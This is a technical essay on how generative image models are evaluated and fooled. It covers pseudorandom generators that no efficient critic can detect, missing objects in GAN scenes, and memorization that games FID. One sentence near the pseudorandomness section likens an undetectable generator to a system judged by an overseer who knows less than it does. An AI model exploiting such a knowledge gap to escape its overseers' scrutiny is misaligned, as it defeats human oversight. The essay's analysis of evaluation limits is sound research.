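Recall and coverage are common measures of how much of the real data a generator reaches. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside a sphere around at least one generated image. Coverage uses spheres around the real images instead, and is the share of them that contain a generated image. In this experiment, coverage hardly changed while the Vendi score fell by almost 90%.

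Other recent papers disagree about whether to trust recall or coverage. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated medical images, prefers coverage because recall can rise as a generator becomes less diverse. When the generated images thin out, the spheres around them grow and take in more real images. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) also finds coverage more sensitive when many random inputs lead to nearly the same output. It reports that R3GAN, a modern GAN design, still has this fault on simple synthetic data. *CADMA* (2026) argues that measures based only on which regions the samples reach can overstate recall, and it scores missing samples and local overproduction separately.

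None of these measures replaces counting duplicates. A generator with exactly 115,000 equally likely images would still produce about 18,400 different ones in a sample of 20,000, which is about the largest sample for which Farnia and colleagues could compute the Vendi score. Removing the repeats would barely change the score. The 2026 results show that large GANs produce a narrower range of images than real data contain, but they do not show how often those GANs repeat an image.

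## A generator that no efficient critic can tell from the real distribution

Arora and colleagues showed that a critic of limited size can fail to distinguish a generator with few distinct outputs from the real distribution, but the number of outputs the generator needs grows with the critic's size. In principle, a large enough critic solves this problem. A big enough network can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, so a generator that no such network can distinguish from the real distribution is close to it in Wasserstein distance. But the network may need a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of values in a sample, which is impractical for images.

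*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds, critics of polynomial size are not enough to ensure that a generator learns the real distribution. Polynomial size means that the critic's size stays below some fixed power of the number of values.

### Pseudorandom generators

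A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic function that stretches a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that looks random. In the definition that *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses, a generator $G$ fools a class of tests with error $\epsilon$ if every test $D$ in the class satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s))=1] - \Pr[D(u)=1]\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $s$ is a random seed and $u$ is a truly random string as long as the output. The largest such gap is an IPM, with the tests as critics.

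A generator that stretches a 10-bit seed to 20 bits can produce at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible strings, so its output distribution differs from the uniform one. A critic that stores the list of outputs accepts every generated string and less than 0.1% of random ones. With a 1,000-bit seed, the list could have $2^{1000}$ entries, which is too many to store, so the critic would need a faster way to recognize the generator's outputs.

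Cryptographers believe that some generators produce output that no efficient critic can tell from the real distribution. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Chen and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that some of these generators are local, meaning that each output bit depends on a fixed number $k$ of seed bits, however long the seed is. They assume that for some constants $k$ and $c>1$, there are local generators that stretch $m$ bits to at least $m^c$ bits and fool every polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with an error that shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/m$.

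Locality keeps the neural version of the generator simple. A network that imitates an arbitrary circuit can become exponentially more sensitive to its input as the circuit gets deeper, which would put it in a more powerful class of functions than the critics it fools.

### The theorem

Let the real distribution $p$ consist of the outputs $H(u)$ of a constant-depth network $H$, where $u$ is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. All the networks here are ReLU networks, built from rectified linear units. Suppose also that $p$ is diverse, which roughly means that no short list of points comes close to covering it. If local pseudorandom generators exist, there is a generator $G$ of constant depth and polynomial size, with $m$ Gaussian numbers $z$ as input, such that

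$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{p} f - \mathbb{E}_{z} f(G(z))\big| \le \frac{1}{d^{\,\omega(1)}} \quad\text{for every critic } f, \qquad\text{but}\qquad W_1(p,q) \ge \Omega(1).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of $G(z)$, $d$ is the number of values in a sample, $\omega(1)$ is an exponent that grows without limit as $d$ grows, and $\Omega(1)$ is a quantity that stays above some positive constant. The critics are all ReLU networks with polynomial size, depth and Lipschitz constant, so they can be much larger and deeper than the generator.

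The averages are over the full distributions, so extra training data would not help. $H$ is a perfect generator, yet the critics score $G$ almost exactly as highly. The result is slightly weaker for Gaussian inputs because the bound on the generator's Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to one over the permitted gap. A generator with a polynomial Lipschitz constant can therefore get the gap below any chosen power of $1/d$, but the proof does not get it below every power at once.

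### Goldreich's generator and the passage to continuous data

The proof works with any local generator. The leading candidate comes from the cryptographer Oded Goldreich. It fixes a rule for combining $k$ bits and, for each output bit, picks $k$ seed positions at random. The positions are public, and only the seed is unknown. A popular rule is Tri-Sum-And, which uses five bits:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5) = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3 \oplus (x_4 \wedge x_5),$$

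where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2 and $\wedge$ is AND. If the five chosen seed bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the first three add up to 0, the AND gives 1, and the output bit is 1.

The rule needs both the AND and the three-bit sum. Without the AND, every output bit would be a sum of seed bits, and among any $m+1$ such sums some subset always adds to zero. Linear algebra finds that subset quickly, and a critic that checks whether those output bits add to zero accepts every generated string but only half of random ones. The three-bit sum keeps the output evenly balanced between 0 and 1 even for someone who knows any two of the five seed bits. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) describes this kind of resilience as a necessary condition for security, and longer outputs require more of it.

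A small neural network can compute the rule. If we write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, addition modulo 2 becomes multiplication, and $x_1x_2 = |x_1+x_2|-1$. Two rectified linear units compute the absolute value. By repeating this construction, a network whose size does not depend on $m$ can compute any rule on five bits.

Suppose a neural critic's average output differed noticeably between these strings and random ones. Then its output would exceed some threshold noticeably more often on one kind of string than on the other. A polynomial-size circuit can compute whether the output exceeds that threshold, so it would break the pseudorandom generator, contrary to the assumption.

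To produce continuous data, Chen and colleagues divide the pseudorandom bits into groups and read each group as a binary fraction. Eight bits, for example, give a multiple of $1/256$. They then feed these fractions into $H$, the perfect generator, in place of truly random input. If a critic could tell the resulting outputs from real samples, then applying $H$ followed by the critic would also tell the pseudorandom bits from random ones.

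The last step replaces the seed bits with Gaussian numbers, the usual input of a GAN. Each number passes through a steep ramp function that outputs $-1$ below $-\xi$, $+1$ above $\xi$, and a proportional value in between. With 50 inputs and $\xi = 0.001$, the chance that any of them falls between $-\xi$ and $\xi$ is at most about 4%. If none does, the generator receives exact random signs.

### Why counting outputs is not enough

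A generator can leave out almost every possible sample and still be close to its target distribution. For example, if it outputs only the midpoints of 1,024 equal intervals between 0 and 1, each equally often, its Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution is only $1/4096$.

Strings of $\pm1$ avoid this problem because any two different strings are at least 2 apart. In the example with 10 seed bits and 20 output bits, at least $1023/1024$ of the probability must move a distance of 2 or more, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.998. Continuous samples have no minimum spacing, and a Gaussian seed gives the generator infinitely many possible outputs, so this counting argument doesn't apply to them directly.

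The theorem requires a diverse target distribution to ensure that the generator's distribution is far from it. A distribution is $(N,\beta)$-diverse if every distribution on at most $N$ points is at least $\beta$ away from it in Wasserstein distance. A generator with $m$ seed bits has at most $2^m$ outputs, so its distribution is at least $\beta$ away from a $(2^m,\beta)$-diverse target. Replacing the seed bits with Gaussian inputs changes the generator's distribution very little in Wasserstein distance, so it stays far from the target.

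Diversity is easy to achieve in high dimensions. Chen and colleagues show that any distribution on as many as $\tfrac12(d/18)^{d/2}$ points is still a distance of at least $1/2$ from the distribution of $d$ independent uniform numbers. For $d=100$, that is more than $2^{122}$ points. A distance of $1/2$ is small in this space, since two random samples of 100 numbers are typically about 4 apart.

They also prove that some random networks, with each layer at least 10% wider than the one before, almost always produce diverse distributions. Real photographs are surely diverse in this sense, but it is much less clear whether a constant-depth network can generate them exactly, as the theorem also requires.

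### The experiment with trained critics

Chen and colleagues tested the Tri-Sum-And generator with 50 seed bits and 200 output bits. They trained four critics, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, to separate its output from random bits. On test samples, the critics' loss stayed above that of always answering one half, so they had learned nothing useful.

The trained critics' failure is weak evidence that no efficient critic would succeed, because a simple algorithm breaks a generator of this size. An AND with one known bit is either 0 or equal to the other bit, so guessing 10 of the 50 seed bits makes about 73 of the 200 output equations linear. Linear algebra then gives the other 40 bits, and the remaining outputs show whether the guess was right. Trying all 1,024 guesses takes a laptop seconds at most.

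*Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2021) develops much better attacks of this type against the same rule. These attacks broke every parameter set that earlier researchers had proposed as a challenge. For one set meant to provide 128 bits of security, the attack was faster by a factor of about $2^{61}$.

Such attacks don't contradict the theorem, because it concerns what happens as the seed grows. With 1,000 seed bits and 4,000 output bits, the simple attack would have to guess about 120 bits if it chose at random which bits to guess, and so would have to solve about $2^{120}$ linear systems.

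Other evidence supports the assumption. Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms, including linear-algebraic attacks and some kinds of backtracking search, cannot break Goldreich's generator. *Time-Space Tradeoffs* proves, without unproven assumptions, that algorithms with limited memory cannot tell the generator's output from random bits when they read it as a stream, provided the rule is resilient enough.

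AI systems have recently tested related assumptions. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time. This doesn't rule out local generators, which need only resist polynomial-size attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes an AI-found attack on lattice-based encryption that would take a quantum computer more than $2^{1000}$ operations.

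### Why an unconditional proof would be a breakthrough

The second theorem of Chen and colleagues shows why the assumption would be hard to remove, even for much weaker critics. Suppose somebody constructed an explicit generator that stretches $m$ uniform numbers to about $m\log m$ numbers, and proved that no constant-depth ReLU critic with slightly more than $d$ neurons ($d^{1+\delta}$ for a small $\delta$) could tell its output from uniform numbers. That proof would imply $\mathsf{TC}^0 \ne \mathsf{NC}^1$, a long-standing conjecture about circuits.

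$\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a limit. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ circuits use only ordinary gates, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

The proof turns the generator into the hard problem of deciding whether any seed produces a given string. Half the test strings come from the generator and half are random. Ignoring the few random strings that some seed also produces, a circuit's accuracy is one half plus half the gap between its acceptance rates on generated and random strings. If every circuit in a class has a gap of at most 0.02, none can classify more than about 51% of the strings correctly. A few rectified linear units (ReLUs) can imitate a threshold gate, so a generator that fools the ReLU critics also fools threshold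 circuits of similar size and depth.

The problem is in $\mathsf{NP}$, the class of problems whose positive answers are easy to check, because anyone with the seed can run the generator and compare the outputs. The proof would therefore yield an explicit problem that is hard for threshold circuits. Complexity theorists already knew that improving the best lower bound, which dates from 1997, even slightly would separate $\mathsf{TC}^0$ from $\mathsf{NC}^1$.

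*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still listed super-polynomial lower bounds for $\mathsf{TC}^0$ as a central open problem. AI has since made progress on neighboring questions. An OpenAI proof from November 2026 implies that ordinary circuits need more than linear size to decide whether all the items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) puts the bound at about $n(\log n)^{\eta}$ for some unspecified $\eta>0$. This grows more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$, and it applies to ordinary circuits rather than $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits.

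Proving that local generators exist would be harder still, since it would imply $\mathsf{P} \ne \mathsf{NP}$. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post about the recent AI proofs, Aaronson (2026) expects a proof of $\mathsf{P} \ne \mathsf{NP}$ before long, and expects AI to find algorithms that break some encryption in current use. A proof of $\mathsf{P} \ne \mathsf{NP}$ alone would not establish that local generators exist.

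### Whether an undetectable difference matters

The theorem shows that a bad generator with an excellent score exists, not that training would find it. Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce one, and suggest that it may steer generators away from such solutions. Their construction uses full knowledge of $H$, which is not available during GAN training.

*Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023) gives a related reason for doubt. It studies learners that imitate an unknown object too large to read in full, such as a function with exponentially many inputs. There, the learner and its model need at least roughly as much computing power as the critics they have to fool. A pseudorandom generator can fool critics with much more computing power than it has, because its designer knows the target, uniform noise, in advance.

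Even if training did find such a generator, most users might be no worse off. An efficient program that scores each sample's usefulness is a critic, so its average score must be nearly the same for real and generated samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that the output should be good enough for people and any practical application. The same reasoning limits which faults can go undetected. If real photographs often contain bicycles and a generator never draws one, a network that recognizes bicycles can detect the omission.

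Judging samples in groups does not help either. If a critic had a gap of $\delta$ on groups of $s$ strings, we could replace the real strings with generated ones one at a time, and at least one replacement would contribute at least $\delta/s$ of the gap. An efficient critic could then use that difference to tell a single real string from a generated one, which the assumption rules out. Counting duplicates fails for the same reason. A batch would need about 40 million strings for an even chance of a repeat with 50 seed bits, and more than $2^{500}$ with 1,000 seed bits.

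Chen and colleagues suggest that Wasserstein distance may therefore be too strict a goal, and that a better measure would account for computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines such a measure of randomness, based on how well a program with limited running time can compress the data. If a secure generator stretches 1,000 bits to 4,000, its output has at most 1,000 bits of ordinary entropy but looks like it has almost 4,000 to an observer who cannot find the seed.

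*Defensive Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to learning. It gives an efficient procedure for building models of observed outcomes that a chosen class of tests cannot distinguish from the outcomes themselves. The procedure does not assume that the data come from a fixed distribution.

These arguments cover only users who have the samples and today's algorithms. A better attack can expose a difference that earlier tests missed, as happened with the challenge parameters for Goldreich's generator. Anyone who has the seed can identify a sample immediately by running the generator once and comparing the result. A random string of 4,000 bits has a matching 1,000-bit seed with probability at most $2^{-3000}$, so a matching seed is practically proof that the string came from the generator. The generator's owner could keep the seeds and recognize its samples years later, while a critic without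 them, like an overseer who knows less than the system it judges, could not tell the samples from random strings.

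## Scene generators that leave out people and other objects

Missing objects are much easier to detect than pseudorandomness. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, checked image generators for omissions across 336 object classes. They chose generators of scenes, such as bedrooms and church exteriors, because a scene divides naturally into objects that a program can measure. Some of the best generators of the time left out people, cars, fences and several kinds of furniture.

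### Counting objects pixel by pixel

The check uses a segmenter, a network that assigns every pixel of an image to an object class. Bau and colleagues segmented 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones, then compared the average number of pixels in each class to find which objects take up too little or too much of the generated images. They call the results generated image segmentation statistics.

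They also summarized the comparison in one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD), which applies the FID formula to these pixel counts instead of Inception features. The bedroom generators were WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a gentler constraint on its critic, and two later designs for large images, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN.

| Images compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
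| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row shows how much of the distance comes from sampling noise. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those right but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps from bedrooms, and people, cars and fences from churches.

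None of these generators trained against the segmenter, so it served as a held-out critic, but it cannot detect objects outside its 336 classes. Pixel totals also ignore position, so a lamp on the ceiling counts the same as a lamp on a table. FSD is less sensitive to missing classes that usually fill few pixels, because it squares the differences in average counts. If a generator omits one class that usually fills 20% of the image and another that fills 0.2%, the first adds 10,000 times as much to that part of the distance.

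A low count may mean that the generator left people out, or that it drew them so badly that the segmenter labeled them as something else.

### Rebuilding photographs from the later layers

Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image the generator could produce. The simplest method is to search for the random input $z$ whose output $G(z)$ best matches the photograph. On a 15-layer Progressive GAN, this search got stuck on poor matches. Training a network to predict $z$ from the image, or combining the two methods, did little better. All three methods failed even on images the generator had made, for which an exact match exists, so a poor reconstruction of a real photograph would not show that the generator couldn't produce it.

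The solution, layer inversion, splits the generator in two. The early layers turn $z$ into an intermediate list of numbers $r$, and the later layers, $G_f$, turn $r$ into an image. Bau and colleagues searched for $r$ instead of $z$. Every image the whole generator can produce comes from some $r$, so

$$\mathrm{range}(G) \subset \mathrm{range}(G_f).$$

If no value of $r$ makes the later layers produce an image, the whole generator cannot produce it either. But the early layers may never output some values of $r$, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the full generator can draw the scene.

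The search begins with an estimate of $z$ from a chain of small networks, each trained to undo one layer. It then runs this estimate through the early layers, adds a correction after each, and adjusts the corrections until the final image is as close as possible to the photograph. A penalty keeps the corrections small. On images the generator had made, the method was more than 99% accurate.

When reconstructing real photographs, the generator left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence entirely, rather than drawing them badly. When Bau and colleagues gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining room, the table with its white cloth looked like a bed with a white sheet in the reconstruction.

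The reconstructions are strong evidence of omission but not proof, because the proof about the later layers applies only if the search finds the best $r$. The accuracy test used 100 of the generator's ordinary outputs, which probably contained few large figures, so it doesn't directly show that the search would have found a person if the later layers could produce one.

### Why leaving people out costs so little

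A generator that never draws people can still produce images that each look real, since a photograph of a church with nobody in front of it is plausible. The fault appears only across the whole collection, in the proportion of images that contain people. A critic that judges one image at a time can penalize this only indirectly, by rating images without people as slightly more likely to be generated.

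The penalty for leaving out an object can be small even when the object is common. Suppose a fifth of real photographs contain people, and the generator never produces people but is otherwise perfect. The ideal discriminator outputs $0.8/1.8$, or about 0.44, for every generated image, compared with 0.5 for a perfect generator. It outputs this same value for every image without people, so small changes to the image don't improve the score.

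Suppose the generator puts people in a fifth of its images but draws them so badly that no real photograph resembles those images. The ideal discriminator outputs 0 for them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the generator minimizes in the ideal game, is then about 0.139, compared with 0.075 when the generator leaves people out. The generator therefore does better by leaving people out until it can draw them convincingly.

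This explanation goes beyond what Bau and colleagues measured, because they did not examine any discriminator. They counted pixels to show that people are scarce in the generated images, and they used reconstructions to show specific photographs that a trained generator could not reproduce. They also suggest that a GAN can skip objects that are too hard to generate while keeping average image quality high.

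Alternatively, the generator may have been unable to draw people no matter what the critic rewarded. The reconstructions are consistent with this explanation, but they come from the end of training. A generator that gained nothing from drawing people would also end up unable to draw them, so the inability could be a result of the critic not penalizing missing people, as well as a cause of their omission.

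A low penalty for omission probably doesn't fully explain the missing people either. Bau and colleagues point out that the church generator neglected people even though they are more common in the real photographs than some other classes, such as fountains. Other things being equal, omitting a more common object incurs a larger penalty, so how hard an object is to generate presumably matters too. Bau and colleagues don't settle why the generator leaves people out.

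### Classifiers as a second check on proportions

Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry had earlier found skewed class proportions using a classifier instead of a segmenter, in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2018). They trained a GAN without class labels on a dataset with equally many images of each class, then used the classifier to label the GAN's output. A perfect generator would produce every class equally often.

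The study tested five GANs on faces and four on rooms. With three kinds of room, the generated images were split fairly evenly among them. With five (bedrooms, conference rooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms), some kinds nearly disappeared from the generated images. The classifier used to label the images was 93.7% accurate on real photographs of the five kinds, so its ordinary errors are too few to explain this.

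In some of the GANs, the most common class also changed repeatedly during training. This suggests that the networks were not permanently unable to draw the neglected classes, because the same network had produced many of them at another stage.

Santurkar and colleagues then looked for missing variety within classes, which they call covariate shift. The images match their labels but appear in the wrong proportions. They trained one GAN on smiling faces and another on unsmiling ones, trained a new classifier only on the generated faces, and tested it on real photographs. To check the quality of the generated faces, they used a classifier trained on real faces, which assigned the intended label to 93% to 98% of them.

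| Training images for the new classifier | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Accuracy of a deep classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 156,160 real | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| 610 real | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| About 150 real | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| 156,160 from WGAN | 83.4% | 65.3% |
| 156,160 from ALI | 80.1% | 55.8% |
| 156,160 from DCGAN | 77.1% | 63.3% |
| 156,160 from Improved GAN | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| 156,160 from BEGAN | 69.5% | 64.1% |

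Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the generated sets were only as useful for training a classifier as a couple of hundred real images. That figure is rough, because WGAN's faces were as useful as more than 610 real ones for the linear classifier, and every GAN's faces were as useful as fewer than 150 for the deep one. Drawing ten times as many samples barely helped, which suggests that the first batch did not lack variety just because it was too small.

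Each class came from its own GAN, so the deep classifier may also have done poorly because it learned to tell the two GANs apart by their artifacts instead of learning what a smile looks like. A later test avoids this problem by using a single generator that takes the class as input. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) reports that training a classifier only on images from BigGAN-deep cut its accuracy on real photographs by 27.9%. The test also showed which classes the generator had captured poorly.

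### What current image generators omit

Most image generators now draw from a text prompt, which makes it easier to distinguish what a generator leaves out from what it cannot draw. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) gave several diffusion models plain prompts for 30 everyday objects, then prompts that named a particular variety. Asked only for an airplane or a table, the models nearly always drew passenger airplanes and wooden tables, though they could draw military airplanes and glass tables on request. Some things they could not draw even when asked, such as a bed without pillows.

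Diffusion models also make this kind of omission, and they mostly train without a discriminator, so a discriminator is not necessary for it to occur. The training data explain much of it. In a model whose training images Teotia and colleagues could examine, the balance of varieties in the data correlated with the balance in the output at 0.85. Flying birds were an exception, fairly common in the data but rare in the output.

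Even an object that the prompt names may go missing. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of the prompt carries a signal of whether an object is being left out. Acting on that signal during generation reduced omissions without retraining, though it sometimes added too many objects. This suggests the model could already draw at least some of the missing objects.

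The best evidence that an adversarial critic contributes comes from fast image generators. Many are "students" trained to reproduce a slower diffusion model's output in a few steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images per prompt. Every student scored higher than its teacher when judged on one image per prompt, but the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons when judged on the best of several. The students did better on prompts they could already handle, while the teachers' wider range of images eventually included successes on other prompts.

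Wang and colleagues then trained students from the same teacher, with the same architecture and data, changing only the training objective. A student trained against a discriminator outperformed its teacher when each had up to 16 attempts per prompt, but fell behind at 32. A student trained without a discriminator to follow the teacher's denoising path stayed ahead throughout. The experiment measured success on prompts rather than whether people were missing, but it isolates the effect of the objective, which comparisons of finished GANs cannot do.

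A model's images can also look better while covering only a narrow range. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) repeated the classifier test with thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts gave only class names, classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to perform worse, even though classifiers trained on real photographs recognized those images fairly easily. Using detailed captions of real photographs as prompts recovered some of the variety. Unrealistic fine texture also contributed to the poor results, and better captions did little to fix it.

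Auditors can look for omissions beyond a fixed list of objects by learning from images which concepts to check. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 visual concepts from the features of DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. They compared how strongly each concept appeared in 10,000 real images and in images that four diffusion models made from the same captions. The models underproduced concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white backgrounds of documents, and overproduced others such as palm trees and wood textures. They generally did worse on rare concepts. This list is almost a hundred times as long as the segmenter's, but Bohacek and colleagues note that it still misses anything DINOv2 represents poorly.

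For images of people, the choice of categories and target matters even more. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) prompted three recent models with places, occupations and surnames, classified the people in the images by race, and compared the shares with US demographic data. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented people classified as white more than the other two models did. Because the target is the US population, a generator that perfectly matched a skewed training set would still fail. Mucher and colleagues also measured skin tone and the similarity between images, since a model could match the racial shares and still draw some groups with less variety or lower quality.

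## Copies of the training set that earn the best scores

A generator that outputs randomly chosen training images leaves out nothing that a segmenter or classifier could count as missing. It also scores well with any critic that compares the average features of its output with those of the training set. Comparing with held-out photographs instead changes little, because they come from the same distribution as the training images and have nearly the same feature statistics.

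In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) measured how much a generator gains by copying the training set. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10, then scored both its images and the training set, treating the training set as another generator's output.

| Score | GAN | Memorized training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
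| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| New critic, against training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.00017 |
| New critic, against test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The 5.63 is the FID between two sets of real photographs, so even a perfect generator could hardly improve on it. The GAN beats the memorized training set only in the last row, where the critic is a network trained from scratch to separate the generator's images from held-out photographs. Gulrajani and colleagues propose the memorized training set as a baseline that a generator must beat to be useful.

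Storing a small part of the training set is often enough to outscore a GAN. For a GAN trained on small ImageNet pictures, it took only 32 stored training images to beat its Inception Score and 1,024 to beat its FID.

People exploit this when there is something to win. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe a public contest to generate pictures of dogs from 20,579 training photographs, with $2,000 for each of the top five teams. They expected contestants to game FID by copying training images, so they multiplied it by a penalty. The penalty depends on $s$, the average distance between a generated image and its nearest training image, measured in an image classifier's features. If $s$ falls below a threshold, FID is multiplied by about $1/s$, so a distance of 0.2 makes the score about five times worse.

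The contest drew 924 teams and more than 11,000 submissions. Bai, Lin and colleagues read the code of the top 1,000 and found that memorization was still the most prominent form of cheating. Some contestants submitted the training images, while others built GANs designed to memorize. A few copies differed enough from the originals to escape the penalty, and the organizers caught them only by reading the code.

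### Why a small sample cannot expose a stored set

Gulrajani and colleagues give a general reason why scores such as FID reward memorization. Suppose $m$ samples from a generator are always enough to estimate a score $D(p,q)$ to within $\epsilon$. Let $\hat q$ be a copycat that stores $m^2$ random outputs of the generator $q$ and replays them. Then

$$\big|D(p,q) - D(p,\hat q)\big| < 2\epsilon.$$

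The argument uses the birthday paradox again. If we draw $m$ images from a store of $m^2$, the chance that no image repeats is about 61%. A sample without repeats looks exactly like $m$ fresh outputs of $q$, so the estimate is the same whichever generator produced the sample. The estimate must lie within $\epsilon$ of both true scores, so the scores differ by less than $2\epsilon$.

When $q$ is the real distribution, this result applies to training sets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the square root of 50,000 is about 224. Any score that can be estimated accurately from 224 samples must be almost perfect for the memorized training set. The bound of Arora and colleagues depends on the size of the critic, but this one holds for any way of computing the score, including a panel of people who look at 224 images.

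There are two ways around the result. One is to use a score that needs far more samples than the square root of the training set's size, which is practical because a GAN can produce 50 million small images with a reasonable amount of compute. The other is to compare the generated images directly with the training set, which the argument does not cover.

### A new critic as a held-out test

The network critic in the table takes the first route. Its score is a neural network divergence, which turns the neural net distance of Arora and colleagues into a test. The version that Gulrajani and colleagues built processes 25 million generated images. If the generator has only 50,000 stored images, the network processes each one about 500 times, so it can detect memorization by learning to recognize individual images.

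This ability depends on the critic's size. On the small ImageNet pictures, a generator would have to store more than a million training images to beat the GAN. With a critic a quarter as wide, 32,768 images were enough.

The test is itself biased, because it closely resembles the discriminator that a GAN trains against. On CIFAR-10, where lower scores are better, the GAN scored 12.97 and the memorized training set 14.62. Two generators trained without a discriminator did worse than memorization, scoring 16.17 and 18.11. The experiment doesn't show whether they were really worse or whether the critic favors generators trained on an objective like its own. A critic large enough to memorize the generator's images can also memorize a small test set, which distorts the score. When Gulrajani and colleagues evaluated 64 GANs against 10,000 test images and again against 1.29 million, the two sets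 of scores were strongly correlated, so a small test set seems at least to preserve the ranking.

A more serious weakness is that random noise can pass for variety. In *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) built a generator that replayed 1,000 stored handwritten digits, adding fresh noise each time. The digits stayed legible, but the critic never received the same image twice, and the generator scored far better than one that replayed all 60,000 training digits without noise. To fix this, they trained the critic on a fixed set of 60,000 generated images, and adding noise then made the score worse. For real GANs the two procedures gave similar scores, so GAN outputs probably contain much less noise than this artificial example.

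Thanh-Tung and Tran also show that a generator can achieve perfect recall by storing just the two training images that lie farthest apart. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn around generated ones. If each sphere reaches to the nearest other generated image, its radius is the largest distance between any two training images, so it contains the whole training set. Precision, the share of generated images that fall inside spheres around real ones, is also perfect because both stored images are real.

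### Searching a generator for its training images

Whether ordinary GANs copy their training data is a separate question from whether copying would earn a good score. Arora and Zhang found generators that produced a limited number of distinct images, but when they compared generated images with the nearest training photographs, the two were visibly different. A lack of variety therefore does not imply copying. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, started instead from a real photograph and searched for the random input that makes the generator best reproduce it.

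This search got stuck on bedroom and church scenes when Bau and colleagues tried it, but it usually works on faces. Webster and colleagues compared how accurately a generator reproduces photographs from its training set and photographs it never trained on. A generator that has memorized its training images should reproduce them more accurately. They measured the difference between the two median errors as a fraction of the error on unseen images, and used a standard statistical test to check whether the two sets of errors could have come from the same distribution.

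They compared GANs with two kinds of generator that learn partly or wholly by reconstructing images. Generative Latent Optimization (GLO) has no discriminator. It assigns each training image a fixed random input and trains the network to produce the image from that input. CycleGAN translates images between two collections, such as male and female faces. It trains with discriminators but must also recover each original from its translation. For CycleGAN, they used the error in recovering the original instead of a search.

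| Generator, trained on faces | Training images | Gap in median error | Memorization detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 1.8% | no |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 2.2% | no |
| CycleGAN | 256 | 48% | yes |
| CycleGAN | 4,096 | 26% | yes |
| GLO | 128 | 97% | yes |
| GLO | 1,024 | 76% | yes |
| GLO | 8,192 | 17.5% | yes |
| GLO | 26,000 | 3.7% | no |

Webster and colleagues attribute GLO's memorization to its reconstruction loss, which ties each input to a particular image. An ordinary GAN generator has no such pairs. It never receives a training image directly, only the discriminator's feedback on its outputs. FID did not reveal the memorization in GLO.

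In the last row, the test detected nothing at 26,000 images, even though GLO trains explicitly to reproduce its training images. The GANs were trained on at least that many, because Webster and colleagues could not get good results from GANs on small sets. Their negative results therefore don't show that adversarial training protects against copying.

The test is also applied to the whole training set at once, so it can miss a few copies. Suppose a generator reproduced one training image in a hundred and treated the rest like unseen images. The two distributions of errors would differ by at most one percentage point, and detecting that difference at the 1% significance level would take roughly 50,000 images on each side, more than the training set contained. The test doesn't detect partial copying either. One GAN trained on photographs of towers produced recognizable pictures of the Eiffel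 Tower.
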